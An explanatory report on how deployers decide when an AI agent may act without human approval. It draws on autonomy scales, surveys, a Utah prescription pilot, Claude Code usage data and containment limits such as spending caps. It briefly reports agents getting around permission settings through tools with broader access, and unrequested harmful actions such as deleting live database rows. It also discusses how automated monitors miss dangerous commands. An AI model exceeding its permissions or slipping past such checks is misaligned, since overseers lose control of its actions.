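# How organizations decide an AI agent is trustworthy enough for autonomy

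## The decision to let an AI agent act without approval

A retailer that handles refunds with an AI agent has to decide whether the agent may pay a customer before a clerk approves the payment. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as software, databases or payment systems. The refund agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy and calculates the refund. If it then pays without approval, a mistake that a clerk might have caught and fixed in a few minutes sends out money that the retailer may never recover.

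The retailer is the deployer, the organization that puts an agent to work. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the agent or its underlying model. A retailer may well depend on two vendors, a software firm for the refund agent and an AI laboratory for the model. The clerk's approval is a human checkpoint, where a person must approve, correct or reject what the agent proposes. Removing the checkpoint increases the agent's autonomy, the extent to which it may act without a person approving or carrying out the step.

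A deployer's autonomy threshold is the evidence it requires, or the highest failure rate it will accept, to let an agent act without approval. Suppose a clerk's check costs a retailer $1 in wages, a wrong refund costs $50 on average, and the clerk catches every wrong refund. Checking then saves money only if more than 2% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong, so a retailer that considered only cost would set its threshold at a 2% failure rate. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, the break-even rate rises to 4%.

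The calculation assumes that errors are small and unrelated, so it would fail if a fraudster found a single flaw and exploited it ten thousand times. It also assumes that the failure rate is known, but the retailer has to estimate it from a trial, the vendor's word, the clerk's record of rejections, or the absence of trouble so far. Much of the disagreement about autonomy is about which of these to believe.

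### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role that remains for the agent's user. They define a user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, whether a person or another AI agent. For the refund agent that is most naturally the clerk who passes cases to it. (The customer sets each case in motion but has no say in how the agent works.) Applied to refunds, the five roles look roughly like this:

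| Level and user's role | Who does what | The refund agent at this level | The clerk's means of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Finds the order and drafts a reply when the clerk asks; the clerk pays | Runs the whole process |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Deals with late deliveries while the clerk deals with damaged goods | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
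| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Works through the queue and asks how lenient to be with a regular customer | Pauses the agent, sends feedback, requests changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only at an obstacle or for sign-off | Pays refunds under $100 and asks the clerk to approve larger ones | Lists in advance the actions that need approval, then approves or rejects |
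| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | Pays every refund that it judges valid | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Most arguments about refunds are about where to set the threshold within the approver level. A retailer that requires sign-off on every refund above $5 and one that requires it only above $5,000 both use the clerk as an approver, so readers can infer little about the threshold from the label. It is also hard to list the actions that need approval. Feng and colleagues count this among their open problems, because a developer can instruct an agent to ask before doing anything consequential, but the agent may misjudge what is consequential. A single $40 refund is trivial, but the thirtieth to the same address in a month is probably fraud, which an agent can't detect from the amount alone.

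Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks of observer-level autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, partly because small errors compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. They make exceptions for work so complex that a person's involvement demonstrably makes the result worse, and for closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. A refund agent fits neither exception well, because clerks understand refunds and the agent sends money outside the organization.

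Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre agent run alone on a simple, well-defined task. So upgrading the refund agent's model doesn't raise its autonomy level unless someone decides to raise it. The researchers also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. A refund agent that can only issue $10 store vouchers, but does so without supervision, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. If it had access to the bank account and the customer database but had to ask before each payment, it would have more agency and less autonomy. The retailer can adjust the two separately, so if it is worried about giving the agent too much of one, it can limit the other.

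Feng and colleagues sketch a procedure, called an assisted evaluation, for finding which level of autonomy suits an agent. The tester picks a success rate, T, and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the tester runs the tasks again with a user who can only approve or reject. After each further failure, the user becomes more deeply involved, until the agent reaches T. The result is the least help the agent needs to reach T. This is a little hard to square with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability, since an agent that needs less help is in an obvious sense more capable. T is also an input to the procedure, so the deployer, or the outside body that Feng and colleagues would like to see certify agents, still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

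Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has levels of driving automation. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and pairs higher levels with more rigorous controls.

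### How much autonomy deployers grant

Companies seem to have become warier of letting agents change live software without review during the summer of 2026. In July and again in August, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asked respondents whether their organizations let agents make production changes, meaning changes to code or systems in use by customers and staff, based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents said they either already allowed some such changes or were building toward them within the next year, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, a statistically significant increase.

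The 56% combines the 32% whose organizations already allowed unreviewed changes with the 24% whose organizations were still building toward them. The 32% allowed such changes only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked at organizations without autonomous agents. That leaves about 118 people, so the 32% represents about 38. Even if those 118 were a random sample, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

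Plumb acknowledges that July and August drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so the difference between them may not reflect a change in the wider market. The August group also contained more people with the final say on AI purchases, 53% against 44% in July. This probably does not explain the drop, because the share allowing or building toward unreviewed changes also fell among those final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Plumb does not give a cause. The drop cannot be a response to the September essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models, because the answers predate it.

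Another hint that the two groups differed is that reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, which is hard to believe as a one-month change in what companies do. If the groups differed that much in their tools, they may have differed in their caution too. Still, the August answers are consistent with each other. Respondents used automated tests heavily, but many declined to rely on them alone. That is reasonable for a group in which 61% of those who test before deployment had seen something pass and then fail in front of customers. When asked which single reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% picked human review workflows and 21% picked automated evaluation.

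For *From the Edge to the Core*, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 members of the magazine's audience in July 2025. All took part in technology decisions at organizations that had at least considered AI agents. Of these respondents, 6% said their organization fully trusted agents to handle core business processes from end to end, such as purchasing, from finding a supplier to making the final payment. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, 39% trusted them with supervised uses or with complex processes outside the core, and 8% did not trust them for business operations at all. Half of the organizations were piloting or exploring agents at the time, and 9% had fully deployed them.

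The widely cited 6% figure comes from research sponsored by Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services, according to *HBR*, a news story for *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Workato's chief information officer also wrote the opening page, which presents the figure as proof of a "trust gap" that orchestration software, Workato's business, would close. These interests don't make the figure wrong, but it counts only respondents who chose a demanding answer, full trust across a whole core process. A retailer whose agent pays every refund under $100 without approval would truthfully choose the answer for routine tasks, so the 6% would exclude it.

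Other surveys from 2026 give such different results that their questions must account for much of the difference. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports one of the more permissive results, from a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five categories of AI, more than half said that their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes with no human approval. For chatbots and virtual agents, the share was 59%. These figures reflect what managers believe about the systems their teams run, and the categories include older automation that follows fixed scripts and is not an agent as the term is used here. Even so, 87% of the managers wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

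PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes nearly the opposite. In a May survey of 60 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents only look up information. No company fully allowed autonomous action. Among retailers, 5% let agents act with a person's approval, which is at most three companies in a survey this small, and probably one. These results suggest that the refund agent that pays on its own would be rare among large retailers, and that even one that pays after a clerk's approval would be unusual.

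More software developers are using agents at work, but most still limit what agents can do on their own. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. In the survey, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

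The findings are easier to reconcile when grouped by what the software is allowed to do alone. Many companies let software act without approval within tight rules. Far fewer let an agent make consequential changes that nobody reviews, and almost none hand over an entire core process. The samples differ too much to estimate how many organizations allow each level of autonomy.

### The evidence deployers use

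Surveys of permission don't show what persuaded people to give it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best account of this, drawing on two concurrent studies of teams that build working agents, run between April and November 2025. The first consisted of 20 case studies, each based on an interview of 30 to 90 minutes with engineers about one agent. Fourteen of the agents were in full production and six were in a pilot, a limited trial on real work. The second study was an online survey of 47 questions that drew 306 valid responses. The researchers kept the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot.

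The main findings:

- 74% relied on people to evaluate the agent's work. Experts, operators or end users looked at outputs and judged whether they were correct.
- 75% of the case-study teams had no benchmark set, meaning a curated collection of tasks with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users.
- 68% of agents ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

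For the refund agent, a benchmark set might be a thousand old refund requests, each with the correct decision attached. The interviews help explain why most teams had not built such a set. Regulated fields have little public data, so experts have to write the cases by hand, which took some teams months. Where every client has its own tools and rules, a set made for one is of little use for the next. Teams also often have to wait to find out whether a decision was right. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, learns of a mistake only when a claim costs somebody money or a patient has to wait. Code is easier to check because programmers can compile it and run tests.

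Some teams had people review only part of the agent's output. A second AI model scored each output for confidence. An expert reviewed the low-scoring outputs, and the team also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Just over half of respondents used a model as a judge in this way, and every interviewed team that did so also kept people involved. Many teams had no point of comparison. Only 39% had measured the agent against the software or staff it would replace, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Without a baseline, a retailer could learn that its agent gets 3% of refunds wrong but not know whether clerks do better.

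Pan and colleagues note an apparent paradox in their results, which is that teams named reliability as their hardest problem yet already had agents in use. They suggest that teams managed this by restricting agents to short runs, fixed sequences of tasks, read-only access, and internal users who could easily spot errors. Sixteen of the 20 cases followed a structured workflow that people had laid out beforehand. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sealed test environment. The evidence behind these deployments therefore concerned restricted agents and would not automatically apply to the same agents with more freedom.

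It is unclear how far the percentages apply beyond these teams. The researchers recruited interviewees by snowball sampling, starting with teams at large technology companies in their professional network and expanding from there. They advertised the survey at events and an online course connected with the University of California, Berkeley, at an industry meetup and on social media. Respondents could skip any question, and many did. The 74% comes from 31 answers, the 68% from 60, and the 75% is 15 teams out of 20. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

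The data are also old for this field. Teams that named their models were mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all of which predate the models of 2026. The 10-step limit is the finding most likely to be out of date, since a team can allow longer runs as soon as a better model arrives. The lack of benchmark sets depends less on the model, because a stronger agent does not speed up an insurer's verdict or supply labelled refund cases.

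### Four ways of establishing trust

In a more recent study, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about what makes a system trustworthy. The practitioners worked in fields that included telecommunications, defence, cars, aviation, banking, energy and government. Three research teams, in Sweden, Italy and the United States, chose them for the variety of their circumstances, not as a representative sample. The study covered generative AI in software engineering, both as a tool for writing software and as a component inside products, so its findings apply to a refund agent only by analogy.

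The interviewees largely agreed that a system is trustworthy if it does its intended job, does it the same way every time, and has no unintended behaviour. An architect of mobile-network equipment described this as "nothing more, nothing less." Generative models make this standard hard to meet because their outputs vary by design, and a practitioner who knows that eight answers in ten are right may be unable to tell which two are wrong. Bosch and colleagues found four ways of coping with this problem, which they call trust paradigms.

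A deployer has operational trust in a system to the extent that its results in actual use have been acceptable over time. A development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines reasoned this way. Airlines have relied for decades on optimization programs whose workings they cannot see, and they judge the programs by the rosters they produce. This approach depends on fast feedback. It works much better for repairing a schedule on the day of a disruption, where a bad answer shows up in seconds, than for monthly planning, where one can take weeks to show up.

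In engineering trust, the deployer trusts a system because it has passed risk analysis, staged tests and quality gates before going into use. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles described a case in which engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the test cycle. In a controlled trial, the $5 million vehicle strayed off course after its third obstacle and set off its own emergency stop. The consultant blamed the skipped tests rather than the extra autonomy. The weakness of this approach is that the tests are still under development. An architect of driver-assistance systems, who works toward a target of one failure in a hundred million hours, said that the field does not yet have the methods to show that AI meets such a target.

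Statistical trust treats correctness as a rate. The deployer accepts varying outputs as long as errors stay within an agreed margin, and monitors the running system in case they drift beyond it. An architect of defence surveillance systems was content for agents to try a hundred times if they quickly reached an answer within the margin. But the customers struggled to say what margin they would accept.

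An organization that uses containment-based trust relies on the architecture around the model and places no trust in the model itself. For example, the head of a national government's digital platform follows a rule that the model never receives real personal data, so the system masks the data first. Containment is expensive because it can require duplicate models, separate data stores and extra layers of checking.

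Bosch and colleagues do not rank the four justifications, and they found organizations using several at once in different parts of their systems. Almost everywhere, humans still usually reviewed an agent's actions in advance, so these are mostly accounts of how people would justify removing that review. The four can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Suppose a retailer's refund agent has run for six months under a $100 cap with few complaints, but the retailer never tested it systematically. The operational record justifies a higher cap, but on engineering grounds even the current cap has not yet been justified. Someone who favors containment would credit the cap for the quiet six months and would expect them to reveal little about refunds of $1,000. A statistician would want someone to audit a random sample of the refunds that drew no complaint, since a customer who received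 too much money has no reason to report it.

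## The case for extending autonomy as experience accumulates

One answer to the retailer's problem is to treat the refund agent like a new clerk. Managers watch a new clerk handle some cases, let the clerk settle small refunds alone, and raise the limit if mistakes stay rare. They rarely grant that authority on the basis of an exam. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to agents, allowing each step toward autonomy only after the agent has shown it is reliable. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it to medicine.

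The argument is strongest where a test before deployment can't reproduce the conditions of use. A tester can measure how often the agent misreads the returns policy, but it is much harder to predict how people will respond to the agent. Clerks may stop reading its proposals after the first thousand, customers may learn which excuses to try on it, and staff may give it other work once they like it. If the retailer waits for better tests before letting the agent act, it gets no record of how the agent acts and may know little more in a year than it does now.

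A clerk who is careful about refunds is probably careful about exchanges, but an agent's performance on one task is a weaker guide to its performance on another. An agent's behavior can also change suddenly if the vendor replaces the model. A retailer can allow for both differences by granting autonomy task by task and reducing it by one level whenever the model changes.

### From shadow mode to monitored autonomy

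*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes four levels of increasing autonomy. The agent first drafts without acting, then acts after approval, then acts while a person checks a sample, and finally acts freely, subject to later audit. An approval cap like the refund agent's adds a middle stage where only risky actions need approval. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent could qualify leads freely but only draft contract negotiations. Software may lower a level after a severe decline in performance, but only a person may raise one. The paper doesn't specify which results should justify raising a level.

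In shadow mode, the refund agent decides real cases alongside the clerks, but its decisions have no effect. The clerk decides each case without seeing the agent's answer, and someone then compares the two. High agreement counts in the agent's favor, though a reviewer has to look into the disagreements, because some will be the clerk's mistakes. A run of expensive errors keeps the agent in shadow mode. The retailer cannot learn at this stage how clerks or customers react to the agent, since none of them act on its decisions.

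Once the agent starts proposing refunds for approval, the retailer can start measuring the share of proposals that the clerk corrects. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) base a promotion rule on this correction rate. They divide the agent's outputs for one skill into consecutive windows and calculate the rate in each. The agent qualifies for promotion if the rate is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed ceiling. If the deployer has a validated way to score quality automatically, enough outputs must also pass that check. A person must then authorize the promotion. Suppose each window contains 200 refunds, the ceiling is 2%, and the clerk corrects 12, 9, 6 and then 3 refunds in successive windows. The rate has fallen from 6% to 1.5%, so the agent qualifies.

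Taken literally, the rule would hold back an agent that was good from the start. If the clerk corrected two refunds in every window, the rate would stay at 1% and the agent would never advance. A retailer could reasonably drop the requirement that the rate improve. A more serious problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low correction rate may mean the clerk has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting test cases to see whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

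The retailer might next let the agent pay refunds under $100 and keep the clerk's approval for the rest. Before raising the cap, it should check the correction rate for each kind of refund, because a good overall rate could hide poor decisions about damaged goods. If the agent treats a suspicious claim as routine, the retailer should lower the cap or add to its list of risky cases. Larsen and Moghaddam would always require approval for legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold, however well the agent did elsewhere. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) similarly advises small and medium-sized companies to let an agent handle narrowly defined standard cases alone and pass every deviation to a person, but only "after stable metrics and governance". It doesn't specify how stable they must be.

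With sampled review, the agent makes payments without prior approval and the clerk checks some of them afterwards. The clerk should pick which payments to check at random rather than wait for complaints. A low error rate in the sample is a reason to check less, though a sample with no errors cannot show that the true rate is zero. If the error rate rises, or the agent makes one very costly mistake, the clerk should go back to approving payments in advance.

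At the final stage, nobody routinely reviews individual refunds. Staff watch the daily total, the average payment and repeated claims from the same address, and they can stop the agent. Weber and Taneja would have software demote the agent automatically if corrections exceed a set rate or if new cases look too different from past ones. The agent would then have to meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new human authorization to regain its level. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, since a mistaken demotion takes up some of the clerk's time, while a mistaken promotion could cost the retailer a lot of money.

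There is little direct evidence that these rules work. Larsen and Moghaddam present their ladder as a position to test. Weber and Taneja, who work at the AI company Pheo, ran a small trial of whether their system could recover quality when the subject of the requests changed. The trial used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and an AI model as the judge. It did not test whether agents that meet the promotion rule stay reliable afterwards.

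### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying something close to this sequence on real patients. An AI agent from Doctronic handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients according to Healthesystems, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review the decisions afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, they check only a random sample. The state requires consistent safety at each phase before the next can begin.

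The state also specified some of the evidence it wants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report every month how often physicians agreed with the agent, separately for renewals it accepted and renewals it refused. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm to patients it learns of. Either side can end the arrangement at any time.

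Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Whether the 9% disagreement is acceptable depends on how much harm the disputed renewals could have done. About three months into the pilot, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the risk in the disputed cases reported by then from none to "minor-to-moderate" and recorded no serious safety incidents. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review. Agreement is also a proxy for the outcome that matters, the patient's health, which may take much longer to change.

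In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That is a good reason to continue phase one, but it doesn't show whether phase two would be safe. The pilot was still in phase one after five months, which may reflect caution or just a slow flow of patients.

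### How Claude Code users extend autonomy

Most deployers have nothing as formal as Utah's phases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the best evidence of how people extend autonomy informally. It uses two sources of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, individual actions such as running a program or sending a message, from the service through which other companies build on Anthropic's models. This sample covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link the calls into whole sessions. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, for which they could. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the underlying conversations but had a Claude model classify features such as a task's complexity and risk.

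Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the very longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks.

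Experienced Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom. At the time, it asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approve to let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

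Anthropic's explanation is that users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. New users who check every action can stop a bad one before it starts, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the auto-approve and interruption rates are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so they don't show whether the people who turned on auto-approve were the ones interrupting. The reasons for interrupting also varied. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

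Anthropic also claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers measure different things, since an agent might finish a five-hour task in half an hour. A 50% success rate is also a weak argument for leaving an agent alone, unless its failures are easy to spot. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Claude itself judged success, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

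From these findings Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work down without necessarily making it safer. In its view, what matters is whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. This is reasonable for most coding, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It is less convincing for a refund, since the money may be gone before anyone intervenes. But Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible. If other deployers' agents are similar, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would still remove nearly all of the interruptions.

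In August, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans so that the agent no longer asks for approval of each action. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It justified the change partly by noting that users approved 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many were clicking without reading. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so people seem to exercise judgment when the question is worth their attention.

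The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval doesn't lead to safe behavior, but he notes that the automated check missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The new default also doesn't wait for users to learn gradually when to trust the agent, which now starts with as much freedom for a first-day user as for someone with 750 sessions. Anthropic based that decision on its experience across all its users, and the monitoring is largely automated. A retailer that accepts a similar default is relying on the vendor's experience, mostly with programmers, before it has any of its own.

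### Whether growing trust is justified

People can come to trust an agent that doesn't deserve it. The February study measured what users did, but it had little information on whether experienced users lost more work or shipped more bugs. Some of them may have turned on auto-approve because they were tired of clicking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". This fatigue would make auto-approve use rise with experience, just as well-founded trust would.

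Anthropic has since published some evidence about outcomes. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise at the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests or saved code, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or higher expertise. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. This supports the idea that some people supervise agents much better than others, although Anthropic cannot observe whether anyone went on to use the code. The ratings also captured knowledge of the subject rather than time spent with the agent. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if they have never used the programming language. By analogy, a retailer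 should prefer a supervisor who understands refund fraud to one who has merely approved a thousand proposals.

The August announcement includes a more direct measure of harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging for automated checks, but the flagged sessions weren't a random sample, and users chose their own settings. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate for auto mode would look lower even if it prevented no harm. The comparison also doesn't show whether users were right to grant more autonomy as they gained experience.

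Another problem is that experienced users are the ones who stayed. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, 20 of them with auto-approve on. If 50 of the other 80 give up, the share using auto-approve doubles from 20% to 40%, although nobody changed their mind. People who let the agent run and lost work may have left too, and the habits of long-standing users would then reflect mostly good experiences. Anthropic's follow-up offers weak evidence of this: novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, against 5% to 7% for everyone else, though abandoning a session is not the same as abandoning the product. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The auto-approve data covered only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

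Researchers could check for this by following the same users over time and asking those who quit why they left. A deployer can check more easily, because its clerks can't stop using the refund agent as freely as a hobbyist can drop a coding tool. The deployer can count every case, including those that led a manager to switch the agent off.

Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits when people use it for longer, and a rule requiring approval of every action would make its product less convenient. However, only a vendor can observe this many sessions, and Anthropic reported several facts that weaken its case, including the decline in turn length after mid-January and Claude's tendency to overestimate human involvement. The measurements are probably sound, but the claim that models deserve more autonomy needs support from someone with less to gain or from the deployer's own records.

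The most important limit is that organizations learn from experience only where errors show up quickly, as Bosch and colleagues found for operational trust. Errors usually show up quickly in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, finding out whether the agent was right can take considerable effort. Refunds are in between, because customers tend to complain only when they are underpaid. A retailer that learned from complaints alone would gradually make its agent too generous.

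Deployers can partly fix this by creating their own feedback. Besides auditing a random sample of refunds, the retailer could delay each promotion until errors have had time to surface. If disputes over fraudulent claims take 60 days to appear, two weeks without disputes are no reason to raise the cap. Waiting slows the process, and in some fields it would slow it a lot. A harmful prescription renewal might not affect the patient for months, by which time the vendor may well have replaced the model that approved it.

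## The case for limiting what an agent can do instead of trusting it

A retailer that has to wait 60 days for fraud disputes to surface could decide how much it can afford to lose and prevent the agent from losing more. It would then not need to settle whether the agent is trustworthy. Employers already do this with company cards. The bank enforces a spending limit whether or not the finance department is right about the employee's honesty.

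A limit appeals to the retailer mainly because a programmer can quickly check whether the payment system rejects refunds above $50, whereas predicting what an agent will do with an unfamiliar request is difficult. The limit works from the first day, before the agent has any record. It also keeps working if the vendor replaces the model or a fraudster finds an excuse that the agent always accepts. The government platform that hides personal data from its model, one of the cases in Bosch and colleagues, relies on the same reasoning.

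### What a cap on refunds guarantees

Suppose the payment system lets the agent refund at most $50 at a time and $2,000 a day. Even if every refund is wrong, the retailer loses at most $2,000 that day. The retailer can work out this maximum without knowing the agent's error rate, and it is the same whether the agent is excellent or controlled by a fraudster.

Most of the protection comes from the daily limit. With only the $50 limit on each refund, a fraudster who exploited one flaw ten thousand times would take $500,000. The agent could also split a $400 refund into eight payments of $50, and the system would accept each one.

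The total loss depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed. With a cap of $2,000 a day, the worst case is $14,000 if the finance team reviews refunds weekly and $60,000 if it reviews them every 30 days. A retailer could also calculate the cap from the loss it can tolerate. If that is $10,000 and it reviews refunds every five days, the cap would be $2,000 a day.

The cap limits the retailer's losses, but the agent can still lose more money than it saves. At the earlier price of $1 a check, not having the clerk check 40 refunds of $50 each saves $40 a day. If the agent got 10% of them wrong, it would lose $200 a day. That is well within the cap, but the retailer would have done better to keep the clerk's checks. So the retailer can start without knowing the error rate, but it still has a reason to measure it.

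The guarantee also depends on where the cap is. If it is only a line in the agent's instructions, the retailer is trusting the agent to follow them. And the cap has to apply to all copies of the agent together, because ten copies capped at $2,000 each could lose $20,000.

### Other limits and the losses they bound

Each of the common limits bounds a different loss:

| Limit | Applied to the refund agent | Loss it bounds | What can still go wrong |
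| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only access | Looks up orders but can't pay refunds or edit records | Direct changes to money and records | Leaked data; bad advice that a clerk follows |
| Test environment | Works on a copy of past orders | Effects on real customers, if the copy has no link to live systems | Problems that appear only in real use |
| Narrow interface | Can refund an existing order but can't make other bank transfers | Damage from actions the interface leaves out | Misuse of the actions it includes |
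| Spending cap | $50 a refund, $2,000 a day | Money paid out | Harms that involve no payment |
| Step limit | Stops after ten actions on a case | Endless loops and long chains of errors | A harmful first action |
| Reversible actions | Issues store credit that staff can cancel for two days | Errors that staff notice in time | Errors that they notice too late |
| Permissions no wider than the user's | Sees only the orders of the customer it is serving | Access to other people's data | Anything the user could do wrong alone |

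Read-only access was the most common security measure that teams described to Pan and colleagues, with six teams using it. One team's agent investigates incidents in live systems, writes bug reports and proposes a plan, but engineers carry it out. The agent can't take a system down itself, though a wrong report could still lead an engineer to do so.

Three teams used test environments. One team's code migration agent makes and tests its changes in a mirror of the real system, and the changes go live only after software has verified them. This limits the damage the agent can do during testing, but once the changes are live, the team depends on how good the verification was. Another team wrote simplified commands for its live tools and gave the agent access only to those.

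One team tried to give an agent the same permissions as its user, but found this difficult because agents could get around the settings when the tools or documents they used had conflicting permissions. For example, the agent's search tool may have indexed a payroll folder that the clerk using the agent isn't allowed to open.

Step limits were common, but teams usually set them by rule of thumb, partly to keep response times down. These limits may also improve safety, but an agent can still do serious damage in a single step, such as deleting a database.

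The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos, an automation company, limits the agent it uses for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

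According to the case study, errors in the first group do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. This seems too optimistic, because staff can revoke access given to the wrong person but can't undo what that person read or copied in the meantime.

### Harms that a spending cap misses

A refund agent that refuses every customer never comes near its cap. If it wrongly refuses 30 claims of $50 in a day, the retailer keeps $1,500 that it owes, and its accounts look slightly better. Some of those customers will complain, but others will shop elsewhere, and losing a customer who would have spent $500 over the next few years costs far more than the refund.

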